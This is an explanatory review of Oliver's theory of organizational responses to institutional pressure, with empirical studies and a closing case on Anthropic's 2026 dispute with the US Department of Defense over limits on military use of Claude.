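The law raises acquiescence by two points, lowers defiance and manipulation by two, and leaves compromise and avoidance unchanged. The conflict lowers acquiescence by two points and raises each of the other responses by two. When the company faces both, compromise and avoidance tie for the highest score, so the scores don't show which is more likely. The company might compromise by asking the regulator to accept reports without the names of buildings, or avoid the requirement by recording a trapped passenger as a "service delay."

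The scores are also less exact than they look, because Oliver gives no weights and they count every predictor equally. In the last row, acquiescence scores 12, while compromise and avoidance each score 13. If legal coercion counts double, all three score 14. If it counts triple, acquiescence leads by 16 to 15. The theory does not settle a case like this one, in which the predictors favor different responses, and a reader who already knows what the company did can easily find weights that would have predicted it.

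The predictors also overlap. Novotná and colleagues point out that a government strongly signals a new treatment's legitimacy when it endorses the treatment, includes it in its plans and funds it. In Oliver's terms, the same decision raises the expected gain in legitimacy and makes clinics more dependent on government money, so adding up the predictors' scores counts it twice. Weights for the predictors would have to come from data on many organizations. Okhmatovskiy and David (2012) name Goodstein, Ingram and Simons, and Clemens and Douglas among those who have systematically studied when organizations resist.

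For a single case, the scores are more useful as a list of things to find out. If the elevator company can refuse confidential contracts, the conflict matters much less than the table indicates.

### Whether uncertainty leads to conformity

Uncertainty is probably the least intuitive of Oliver's predictors. The usual argument for it rests on the mimetic pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described. According to *Applying Theory to Explain the Influence of Factors External to an Organization*, an article on how healthcare organizations adopt treatments, this pressure is stronger when organizations are less certain which approach is best.

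*Strategic Behavior in Institutional Environments* objects that uncertainty can also lead organizations to try something new, since old habits may not suit changed conditions. It suggests that organizations may imitate each other at first, then start to experiment if the uncertainty lasts. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any behavior would fit some stage of the sequence.

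A more basic difficulty is that uncertainty leads organizations to copy each other, which favors conformity only when the others conform. An uncertain elevator company will send the regulator its reports if most other companies do, and will ignore the regulator's letter if most of them ignore it. This matters most for new demands, because there may be no established practice to copy.

The response also depends on what the company is uncertain about. A company that doesn't know how to prevent accidents may welcome a standard procedure. One that doesn't know whether the regulator will still exist next year has a reason to wait, which looks like dismissal from the outside. Oliver's table allows for some of this. It rates compromise and avoidance, as well as acquiescence, as highly likely under uncertainty, so her hypothesis does not mean that uncertain organizations simply obey.

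### Whether coercion breeds resistance

Oliver's hypothesis that organizations obey the law when someone enforces it sounds safe. Winecoff and Watkins summarize her as predicting the opposite, that organizations are more likely to resist when the law coerces them than when they adopt a norm voluntarily. Their version is not absurd, because people who feel forced may resent it, do as little as possible and look for a way out.

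If a city starts to fine restaurants that leave out calorie counts, more restaurants will print them. But those that print them only to avoid a fine will on average care less about the numbers than those that printed them voluntarily, and some will make the numbers up. The fine therefore increases both compliance and concealment, and reduces open refusal. Comparing restaurants before and after the fine suggests that coercion works, while comparing coerced restaurants with willing ones suggests that it leads to evasion, and each conclusion is right for its own comparison. Oliver's table is compatible with this, because it lists avoidance as moderately likely and defiance as unlikely under strong legal coercion.

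How much organizations conceal depends on whether anyone checks. A company can easily evade a duty to report incidents that only it knows about, whatever the fine, but it will struggle to hide a violation that inspectors can see from the street. The elevator company's legal duty perhaps deserved a full +1 only if the regulator could find out about a trapped passenger without the company's report.

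A law is also weaker when it is not enforced. *The effects of coercion* (Molm, 2010), a chapter on social exchange, explains that people with the power to punish seldom use it because they depend on what the other side gives them, fear losing it, and want to be fair. A regulator that relies on a company for data and expertise may hesitate for similar reasons, although regulators are not individuals in an exchange. A score for legal coercion should therefore take into account the fines a regulator has actually imposed as well as those it could impose.

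It may also matter whether people accept the authority of whoever coerces them. Henisz and Zelner (2012), in *Resistance to Multilateral Influence on Reform*, observe that research on coercion has concentrated on actors that are both powerful and legitimate, such as national governments. They study the political backlash against private investment in infrastructure where multilateral organizations had influenced reform. A party with power but little legitimacy may get a reform adopted, only for others to undo it. Oliver's list of predictors includes the legitimacy an organization gains by conforming, but not the legitimacy of the party making the demand.

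Even a company that intends to obey a new law may push back when it is introduced. Voinea and van Kranenburg report that multinationals in the Netherlands tended to respond to pressure from regulators with short-term tactics aimed at a particular issue, such as lobbying or a press campaign, more than with long-term relationships. The prediction that legal coercion makes manipulation unlikely is therefore more plausible for a settled law than for one that can still be changed.

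### How managers frame a demand

Oliver's predictors mostly describe an organization's circumstances, but organizations in the same circumstances can respond differently. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, looked for an explanation in how managers see their situation. They asked whether managers expect to lose or gain, and whether they expect to lose or gain resources, such as money, or control over the organization's choices.

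George and colleagues tried to reconcile two psychological theories that seem to contradict each other. According to prospect theory, people take more risks when they face a loss and fewer when they have a gain to protect. According to the threat-rigidity hypothesis, people under threat process less information and fall back on familiar routines. George and colleagues applied each theory to a different kind of loss, because prospect theory came from studies of losing tangible things such as money or lives, while the studies behind threat-rigidity concerned people who felt that events were out of their control.

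Copying respected organizations is usually safe, whereas departing from common practice puts an organization's legitimacy at risk. If managers take risks when they fear losing resources, they should depart from common practice. If they fall back on routine when they fear losing control, they should follow it. The predictions reverse for gains, so managers who expect to gain resources should follow common practice and those who expect to gain control should depart from it.

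| What managers think is at stake | If they expect a loss | If they expect a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Depart from common practice | Follow common practice |
| Control | Follow common practice | Depart from common practice |

George and colleagues illustrate each cell with a published case. When Wisconsin reduced its share of the state university system's funding, the university dropped its usual way of budgeting and used qualitative narratives to argue for money. Cities copied the civil service reforms of more established cities, hoping to gain legitimacy and the resources that come with it. Activist organizations adopted conventional structures to keep control when faced with demanding constituents. When market thinking spread through finance, people in finance saw a chance to gain control of the field and founded new professional associations.

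The distinction between resources and control has some support. In earlier studies of how managers interpret events, the two dimensions correlated at only .50 to .56, which suggests that managers often think of one without the other. But resources can buy control, and a company that loses control may soon lose money. George and colleagues expected managers who cannot tell which is at stake to hedge by decoupling, with the organization responding in substance to the more powerful party and symbolically to the weaker one. For instance, if a powerful party threatens the organization's resources and a weaker one threatens its control, they would expect the organization to depart from common practice in substance while appearing to follow it.

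This account differs from Oliver's most clearly when an organization depends on someone for money. Suppose the city government is the elevator company's largest customer and threatens to cancel its contracts unless it sends the same reports as its competitors. Oliver would predict conformity, because the company depends on the city. George and colleagues would predict that managers who see mainly a loss of money will depart from common practice. They acknowledged that dependence and framing might reinforce or counteract each other, and that dependence might influence how managers frame an event, but left these questions to later research.

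The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because departing from common practice is not the same as resisting a demand. The elevator company could offer the city live data from sensors in every elevator, which no competitor provides. That would be risky, but it would give the city more than it asked for. The University of Wisconsin's narratives were also unusual, but the university wrote them to win back the state's money. George and colleagues sometimes describe their predictions in terms of resistance and acquiescence, but their categories measure how closely an organization's conduct resembles that of others, not whether it met the demand. They also left out organizations that do nothing, so they make no prediction about a company that ignores a letter.

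The larger risk is circular reasoning. Under threat, the University of Wisconsin departed from accepted budgeting, while the employers Edelman studied adopted accepted procedures. George and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the university's managers feared losing resources and the employers feared losing control. That may be right, but they were interpreting cases whose outcomes they already knew. If the employers had resisted, one could as easily have said they feared legal costs. To test the idea, researchers need to know how managers saw the demand before they responded to it. George and colleagues proposed interviews, questionnaires, and experiments in which managers read about an invented threat and recommend a response. For a company that won't take part in any of these, the best substitute would be minutes and memos written before the decision.

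## What studies of the predictions have found

Most tests of Oliver's theory check whether a few of the ten predictors explain why some organizations conform to a demand and others do not. Few tests distinguish all five responses, so there is better evidence on whether organizations resist than on how they resist.

### Employers and families

In 1994 Jerry Goodstein applied Oliver's framework to American employers under pressure to help staff combine work and family, for example through childcare or flexible hours. The case suits the theory because no federal law required either, so employers could choose whether to offer them.

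Ingram and Simons (1995), in *Institutional and resource dependence determinants of responsiveness to work-family issues*, repeated and extended Goodstein's analysis with data from the National Organizations Study, a survey of American workplaces. They found that an employer's response depended both on its institutional environment and on whether the parties it relied on for important resources wanted work-family programs. This supports Oliver's decision to combine institutional theory with resource dependence theory. It is weaker evidence for the separate predictors, because an "institutional environment" can include several of them.

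Milliken, Martins and Morgan (1998) found that the share of women employees did not help explain which companies offered these benefits once other factors were taken into account, even though employers with more women might seem to depend more on people who want them. Industry did matter, and companies were also more likely to offer benefits if their senior human resources staff were paying attention to work and family issues and thought that neglecting them would hurt the company's performance. The last finding fits Oliver's prediction about gains in efficiency and George and colleagues' view that managers respond to a demand as they perceive it. But offering the benefits could also have shaped the staff's views, since people who already manage a childcare program have good reason to call it important.

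Davis and Kalleberg (2006), in *Family-Friendly Organizations?*, used the 1996 round of the same national survey to examine four benefits separately. They compared internal economic, external economic and institutional pressures, and found support for all three, but for different benefits. An employer might introduce flexible hours to keep its engineers, and a childcare referral service because every other firm in town has one. A study that combines an employer's benefits into a single responsiveness score can't detect these differences.

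All these studies share the weakness that a list of benefits shows how much an employer provides but not why it provides no more. An employer that offers no childcare may have refused a request for it, promised to look into it and done nothing, or never received a request. In Oliver's terms, the first is defiance, the second is probably avoidance and the third is not a response.

### Banks and steel companies

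Ang and Cummings (1997), in *Strategic Response to Institutional Influences on Information Systems Outsourcing*, asked why some banks gave in to pressure to outsource their computer systems and others did not. They chose banking because it combines fierce competition with strong institutional pressures. They used moderated regression to test whether the same pressure affected some banks more than others.

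Among 226 banks, the tendency to conform or resist depended on the kind of pressure, how much the bank expected to save, whether it had the money to resist, and transaction costs (the costs of negotiating and enforcing a contract). Expected savings correspond to Oliver's efficiency predictor. Having the money to resist is related to dependence, but it describes the organization's own strength rather than its need for what a constituent controls.

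Oliver's ten predictors do not include transaction costs. A bank might agree that outsourcing is cheap and modern but still keep its own systems because it can't write a contract that covers everything that might go wrong. An outsider could mistake this ordinary business decision for resistance to an industry norm. A company's refusal may have a simpler commercial explanation, which is worth checking before using institutional predictors to explain it.

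Clemens, Bamford and Douglas (2008) studied how steel companies responded to upcoming environmental rules, looking at company size, perceived influence and uncertainty. Size is not among Oliver's predictors, and its effect is hard to predict. Pedersen and Gwozdz, who cite the steel study, note that small companies are less bureaucratic and may respond more actively. Large companies are more visible, which gives them a reason to conform, but they also have more resources to resist.

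### The Nordic fashion survey

Pedersen and Gwozdz's survey measured both the pressures on each company and the company's response. In the autumn of 2011, interviewers completed 400 telephone interviews with fashion companies in Denmark, Sweden, Norway, Finland and Iceland, a response rate of about 20%. They spoke to top managers or, failing that, to whoever was responsible for personnel and the environment. More than three-quarters of the companies had 25 employees or fewer.

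The interviewers asked about seven groups: customers, owners, suppliers, employees, public authorities, the local community and competitors. For each group, the manager rated how strongly it made social and environmental demands, how much it could affect the company, and how well those demands fitted the group's other demands, such as those on price and quality. The manager then chose one of five descriptions of how the company typically reacted. Pedersen and Gwozdz could classify 340 companies by the reaction their managers reported most often.

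| Category | Typical reaction to demands | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definers | Go beyond existing and planned requirements | 41 | 12.1% |
| Anticipators | Predict requirements and meet them early | 79 | 23.2% |
| Conformists | Try to meet all requirements | 203 | 59.7% |
| Negotiators | Try to get requirements relaxed | 8 | 2.4% |
| Rejecters | Try to avoid having to meet requirements | 9 | 2.7% |

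About 60% of the companies mainly conformed, 35% went beyond what others demanded and 5%, or 17 companies, resisted. Responses differed little by who made the demand. Of the demands for which managers described a reaction, they reported conforming to 59% of those from public authorities, 58% of those from owners and 46% of those from competitors, the lowest figure. Conformity to competitors was lower mainly because more companies said they went beyond what competitors expected.

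Owners made the strongest demands, averaging 7.4 out of 10, compared with 6.0 for customers. Pedersen and Gwozdz point out that this conflicts with the common view that owners care mainly about profit. But in companies this small, the person answering the phone survey may often have been the owner, rating their own demands.

#### How much consistent demands matter

The survey most clearly supports Oliver's prediction about conflicting demands. Companies were more likely to conform if a group's social and environmental demands were consistent with its other demands (odds ratio 1.40).

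The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In this survey, 203 companies mainly conformed and 137 did not, so the odds of conforming were 203 to 137, or about 1.5. An odds ratio is the number that multiplies the odds when a factor rises by one unit. If consistency rises by one point on the ten-point scale and everything else in the model stays the same, odds of 1.5 become 1.5 × 1.40, or 2.1. A company that had a 60% chance of conforming would then have about a 68% chance, so an odds ratio of 1.40 does not mean that a company is 40% more likely to conform.

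Pedersen and Gwozdz call this factor consistency within stakeholder groups, and illustrate it with different customer segments that want the same thing. But their question asked whether a group's social and environmental demands were consistent with the other things that same group wanted. A retailer that insists on both safer dyes and the lowest possible price would score low, even if every other retailer made the same demands. The result is still relevant to Oliver's predictor of multiplicity, because a supplier to that retailer faces conflicting demands, but it doesn't show what happens when customers disagree with each other.

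Less consistent demands made companies more likely to exceed requirements as well as to resist them. The average consistency score was 7.6 for companies that conformed, 7.0 for those that exceeded requirements and 6.1 for those that resisted. Inconsistent demands seem to give managers more room to choose, and some managers use it to do more than is required.

#### Two results that found nothing

Conflict between groups had no clear effect on a company's response. This appears to contradict Oliver's hypothesis about incompatible demands but leaves it mostly untested, because Pedersen and Gwozdz measured how unequal the pressure was. They subtracted the weakest group's pressure from the strongest group's. If a company's owners demand a great deal and its competitors almost nothing, the company scores high for conflict, although the competitors may not object to what the owners want. If employees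 want a dye works to stay open and neighbors want it to close, the score is zero as long as both press equally hard.

Stakeholder influence, the survey's nearest equivalent to dependence, had no clear effect either. This is more of a problem for Oliver, because dependence is one of the better-supported predictors in other studies. One possible reason is that only nine companies rejected demands, which made the estimate so imprecise that an extra point of influence might have halved the odds of rejection or raised them by half. Pedersen and Gwozdz also averaged influence over all the groups that had any, so a company that depends entirely on one retailer can have the same average as a company that depends moderately on everyone. Oliver would expect only the first to do whatever the retailer asks.

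*Strategic responses to new institutional pressures*, a study of activism among institutional investors in France, found what Oliver predicted. Investors' responses seemed to depend on their business ties with the companies whose shares they held. Banks and insurance companies, which are sensitive to pressure, generally acquiesced. Pension funds and investment funds, which can resist it more easily, tried to co-opt and influence others. This is one of the few findings about the form resistance takes, although it comes from interviews and not from a sample that would allow a statistical test.

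#### Pressure and doing more than anyone asks

Stronger demands were associated with more ambitious responses. Each extra point of average pressure multiplied the odds of being an anticipator by 1.29, a definer by 1.39 and a conformist by 0.72. Pedersen and Gwozdz conclude that pressure encourages companies to look for opportunities, and that activism therefore works.

That may be so, but the same manager described both the pressure and the response in a single phone call. Managers who care about factory working conditions probably notice more demands about them, and a company with a reputation for caring may attract more demands. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations or track changes in a company's response. Pedersen and Gwozdz mention Nike, which at first resisted demands to open up its supply chain and later became one of the first major fashion companies to publish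 a global database of its factories.

#### What the survey could not detect

The 5% who resisted should count as a minimum, because none of the five descriptions covered a company that pretends to conform. Its manager would most likely have chosen "we try to live up to all the CSR requirements." (CSR, corporate social responsibility, was the survey's term for social and environmental commitments.) Companies with little to report may also have declined the interview. Pedersen and Gwozdz tried to limit this by leaving the questions about social responsibility until the end.

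The categories also make the results hard to compare with Oliver's predictions. More than a third of the companies went beyond what others demanded, a response her typology leaves out, and the survey's two kinds of resistance do not match her four. The survey is good evidence that small Nordic fashion companies usually describe themselves as conforming, but it can't show whether the predictors distinguish avoidance from defiance, or defiance from manipulation. Pedersen and Gwozdz add that Nordic countries have a tradition of consensus and cooperation, so companies elsewhere may resist more.

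### How strongly organizations conform in general

Heugens and Lander (2009) combined the results of many earlier studies in a meta-analysis, *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, to settle three old debates in institutional theory. The first was whether the social structure around organizations or their own choices explain how they behave. Heugens and Lander found that social structure influences them weakly.

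This is compatible with a survey in which most companies said they conformed. The survey measures how common reported conformity is, while a meta-analysis of this kind estimates how closely organizations' conduct follows the pressure on them. If nearly all restaurants print calorie counts, including those that nobody has pressed to do so, conformity is common but pressure explains little of it.

The result supports Oliver's general argument, since weak social pressure leaves organizations room to choose, but it does not show that her ten predictors explain their choices. Some of the variation may come from inside the organization. Delmas and Toffel (2008) studied environmental practices at nearly 500 facilities and traced differences partly to which corporate departments had influence.

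The second debate was whether conformity helps or harms an organization. Heugens and Lander found that adopting the forms others expect improves both symbolic performance, meaning how others regard the organization, and substantive performance, meaning how well it does. This finding is more favorable to conformity than one would expect from Meyer and Rowan, who stressed how often expected structures get in the way of the work. It also suggests that managers who conform because they expect to gain legitimacy or efficiency are often right, though studies of performance can't establish whether managers conform for that reason.

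Heugens and Lander identified several characteristics of organizational fields that strengthen or weaken the pull toward similarity, which fits Oliver's view that context matters.

### When the state compels

Legal coercion may be the most important predictor for anyone interested in regulation, but researchers have paid it little attention. Zhang and Greve (2018), in *Delayed adoption of rules*, describe research on compliance with state rules as a very small part of institutional theory. They cite an earlier finding that civil service reform took 37 years to reach every municipality in the American states that required it by law. They note that hardly anyone followed this up, even though municipalities are supposed to enforce the law as well as obey it.

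Zhang and Greve studied a reform that the Chinese state imposed on listed companies from 2005. Many of these companies had both tradable and non-tradable shares, and the reform required them to end the division. About four-fifths adopted it within 15 months. The rest took much longer despite the risk of sanctions, and Zhang and Greve followed adoption until 2012 to find out why.

Two features of a company's relationship with the state predicted how it responded to the reform. The first was exposure, the distance between the company's current practice and the new rule. Companies with low exposure were more likely to delay, and more likely to follow the wording of the reform while departing from its purpose. The second was links to the state that gave the company inside information and a chance to anticipate or shape enforcement, which also made delay more likely. Both effects weakened as more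 companies adopted the reform.

The companies with the most to change had the most reason to resist, but their exposure also made them the easiest targets. An executive whose company had a very large portion of nontradable shares told the researchers that the provincial government held monthly meetings to "encourage" adoption. He expected the meetings to continue until firms like his gave in. A company that already nearly complied with the rule could wait without attracting much attention.

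These findings support Oliver's prediction about coercion, since most companies complied quickly, but also show that the same law coerces some companies more than others. A score for legal coercion should depend on how likely officials are to single out the company and whether it has connections among them. The findings are less useful for predicting open resistance. Chinese companies had little chance of defeating the reform in court or campaigning against it in public, so delay may have been their safest form of resistance.

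Uncertainty was one reason companies in the study delayed. They knew that officials disagreed about the reform and might repeal it, and they did not know how the market would react. By waiting, they could also learn from the mistakes of companies that went first. Pedersen and Gwozdz cite a similar argument by Goodrick and Salancik, who studied Cesarean births in American hospitals and held that uncertain standards give organizations more discretion. Both studies run against Oliver's prediction that uncertainty favors conformity.

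### Entrepreneurs at AI startups

Winecoff and Watkins applied Oliver's framework to AI companies. They interviewed 23 entrepreneurs, seven of them in healthcare, from 20 young American startups. They counted a startup as young if it had raised less than $50 million or had not gone beyond its second major round of venture funding. They chose young companies because these depend heavily on others to survive, which makes the effects of dependence easier to see.

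Some of the entrepreneurs described adjusting their figures to match what investors and customers wanted to hear. One said people expected at least 90% accuracy. If the model fell short, the company could count an answer as correct when it was among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three, and people who saw a number starting with 9 did not ask what it measured. Winecoff and Watkins classify this as concealment. Another entrepreneur trained a model on varied data so it would work in more situations, but found that it looked worse than competitors' models, which had been tested only on easier, more uniform data.

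Entrepreneurs were less accommodating when they could get money from sources other than venture capital. Venture capital was the usual choice, and one entrepreneur said it was simply what founders were told to do. Several avoided it and relied on revenue, grants or crowdfunding, partly because crowdfunding investors, who put in small sums online, would have little control over the company. Winecoff and Watkins see this as defiance, which was possible because the companies had alternatives, as Oliver's dependence predictor implies. However, founders may have looked for alternatives because they already wanted to stay independent. Their wish to keep control also fits Oliver's prediction that organizations resist a loss of discretion.

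#### Privacy law and medical approval

Most of the entrepreneurs approved of privacy law, and some had adopted privacy protections before any strict law applied to them. One company had temporarily stayed out of markets with stricter rules, such as the European Union, a tactic Oliver calls escape. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which some medical AI products need, was much less popular. All but one of those who discussed it found the process legally or financially arduous, and some looked for gray areas and loopholes. The difficulty of approval helped lead one company to drop AI products that the entrepreneur thought could save lives.

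This contrast is better evidence for two of Oliver's other predictors, consistency with an organization's goals and gains in efficiency, than for coercion. Winecoff and Watkins take it as support for their reversed version of Oliver's coercion hypothesis, in which the law produces less compliance than voluntary norms do. The interviews do not support that version, because privacy law and FDA approval both rest on legal coercion. The two differed in how well they suited the companies. Privacy protection matched the entrepreneurs' values, and some thought it gave them an advantage over competitors. They also accepted that the FDA protects patients, and one said that customers trusted its approval more than statistics. But they objected to the expense, the lack of a standard process and what one saw as favoritism toward large drug companies. Testing the effect of coercion would require comparing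 responses to the same rule with and without penalties.

Interviews with 23 people can't establish how common any of these responses are. But several entrepreneurs admitted to conduct that managers in the fashion survey could not have reported, because they had to choose from five polite descriptions.

### Which predictors have support

| Predictor | State of the evidence | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
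| Gain in legitimacy | Some support | Conforming does improve how others regard an organization (Heugens and Lander), but few studies test whether organizations conform for that reason |
| Gain in efficiency | Supported | Expected savings affected banks' responses (Ang and Cummings), and expected effects on performance affected employers' (Milliken and colleagues) |
| Multiplicity | Mixed | Companies conformed less when a group's demands did not fit together, but unequal pressure between groups had no clear effect (Pedersen and Gwozdz) |
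| Dependence | Mostly supported | Supported among American employers (Ingram and Simons), French investors and AI startups, but not in the fashion survey |
| Consistency with goals | Some support, from interviews | AI entrepreneurs welcomed privacy rules that matched their values (Winecoff and Watkins) |
| Loss of discretion | Hardly tested | Some AI entrepreneurs avoided venture capital to keep control |
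| Legal coercion | Some support, but few tests | Most Chinese companies complied quickly, and those with low exposure or links to the state delayed (Zhang and Greve) |
| Voluntary diffusion | Some support | Studies that Boxenbaum and Jonsson review found that firms copy successful and prestigious peers |
| Uncertainty | Hardly tested, with some evidence against | Chinese companies delayed partly because the reform might not last |
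| Interconnectedness | Hardly tested | The suggestion that it explains conformity during the pandemic remains a conjecture |

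## When demands conflict

Oliver's table gives compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation the same rating when an organization faces conflicting demands. In *When Worlds Collide* (2010), Anne-Claire Pache and Filipe Santos objected that this is little help in predicting which of the four to expect. They thought the response depends on people inside the organization, because some may agree with one of the outside parties. If a health ministry and a medical association disagree, for instance, a hospital run by former ministry officials may respond differently from one run by its senior doctors.

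### Pache and Santos's model

Pache and Santos expected conflicting demands to arise mostly in fields that are fragmented and moderately centralized. In a fragmented field, organizations depend on many parties that do not coordinate their demands. In a moderately centralized field, several of these parties are powerful but none can overrule the others. Conflict would be less likely under a single dominant authority, which would settle most disagreements before they reached the organization, or where the parties had no power, because organizations could safely ignore them.

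The model then separates conflicts over goals from conflicts over means. Suppose a museum has two large funders. If both want more people to see its paintings, but one prefers touring exhibitions and the other prefers longer opening hours, they disagree about means. If one wants large crowds and the other wants fragile works kept in the dark, they disagree about the museum's goals. Conflicts over means are easier to settle because the museum can do some of each and few people will feel betrayed. But the distinction is not sharp, because a curator may see touring as a violation of the museum's purpose.

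The next factor in the model is which sides have advocates inside the organization. People bring commitments from their training and earlier jobs, and a funder may have a seat on the board. The museum's staff may care about neither funder's view, they may all be conservators who want the paintings kept in the dark, or they may be divided between conservators and a marketing team. If several sides have advocates, the response also depends on which group has more power. The table summarizes the predicted responses.

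| Who has advocates inside | Conflict over means | Conflict over goals |
|---|---|---|
| No side | Compromise or avoidance | Avoidance, or compromise if both outside parties will accept one |
| One side | Compromise, or avoidance of the demand that nobody inside supports | Defiance of the demand that nobody inside supports, or manipulation of the party behind it |
| Several sides, one stronger | Compromise on the stronger group's terms | Defiance or manipulation on the stronger group's behalf |
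| Several sides, equally strong | Compromise | Paralysis or breakup |

Acquiescence is not an option because the museum can't fully satisfy both funders. Staff who care about neither side mostly want to keep both grants, so they compromise or pretend to conform. Pretending is harder when a demand has advocates on staff, because conservators will notice if the conservation plan isn't carried out. When the funders disagree about goals and only conservators work at the museum, the staff have little reason to compromise with the other funder. If conservators and marketers are equally strong, neither group can impose its view or accept the other's, and the museum may stop making decisions or split up.

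This is more specific than Oliver's row for multiplicity, but it often still leaves both defiance and manipulation possible. It also requires information that outsiders seldom have. If a researcher infers which group was stronger from what the organization did, using that group's strength to explain the organization's response is circular.

Pache and Santos later found a response that the table does not include. In *Inside the Hybrid Organization* (2013), they studied four French social enterprises that gave jobs to the long-term unemployed and had to meet both commercial and social expectations. The enterprises adopted some practices whole from the commercial side and others whole from the social side, rather than compromising on each practice.

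### How pressures travel inside a company

Delmas and Toffel examined a simpler form of internal representation, the influence of corporate departments. They compared two voluntary practices at American industrial facilities. One was adopting ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, which companies often do because customers want it. The other was joining government environmental programs, which helps companies stay on good terms with regulators. Marketing departments deal with customers and legal departments with regulators, so Delmas and Toffel expected the more influential department to determine which outside party a facility responded to. Their survey and archival data supported this.

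The study shows that departments pass on some pressures more strongly than others, but because a facility can adopt both practices, it does not show what happens when the lawyers and the marketers want incompatible things. A company's customers may also explain both findings, since a company that sells to demanding buyers has good reason to adopt the standard and to give its marketing department more influence.

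Crilly, Zollo and Hansen analyzed 359 interviews with managers and outside stakeholders of 17 multinational companies, and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When outsiders knew much less than managers about what the company was doing, managers decoupled deliberately, according to how they saw their interests. When stakeholders wanted incompatible things, practice drifted away from policy without anyone planning it, and the result depended on how far managers agreed about what stakeholders were asking of them. Crilly and colleagues called the deliberate decoupling "faking it" and the unplanned drift "muddling through."

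A gap between policy and practice is therefore weaker evidence of concealment when demands conflict than when a company faces one clear demand. The sample of seventeen companies is small, but interviews with outsiders provided a check on what managers said about themselves.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, over limits on the military's use of Anthropic's Claude models. The government wanted fewer restrictions, the opposite of a safety demand. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

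American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department had its own version with looser terms than the commercial one, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Starting in December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations. On January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

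Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency. The law Hegseth later cited in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that using the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

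Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military work. He made the designation formal on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

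### The reasons each side gave

Anthropic defended its limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be grave. For its limit on surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes it possible to do with information about Americans. Anthropic also held that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded." Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

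The department's main argument was about who makes operational decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." According to the radio station WFMD, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic could reply that the department would then lose nothing by accepting limits on these uses. To this, the department could answer that existing law is sufficient and that a supplier should not interpret it in the middle of an operation.

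Michael cited two incidents as grounds for concern. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

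Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) defended the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the department to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

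### How OpenAI and others answered

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Sam Altman wrote on X that the agreement included OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favor of human responsibility for the use of force. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater."

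Whether OpenAI compromised or acquiesced depends on the wording of its contract. If the contract forbids uses that the law allows, OpenAI obtained a concession, so its response was a compromise. If the contract only restates the law, OpenAI acquiesced by accepting what Anthropic had refused. Altman and Amodei both had an interest in how people saw the deal, so neither man's description settles the question.

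There is less evidence about the other companies. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so a company that has signed a new one since then has probably agreed to the clause, though the tests do not show what terms Google and xAI accepted. Some employees disagreed with their companies' position, and a group from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

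### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws. Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law allowed. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

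In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation. It said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" while the country was in an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favored more AI regulation.

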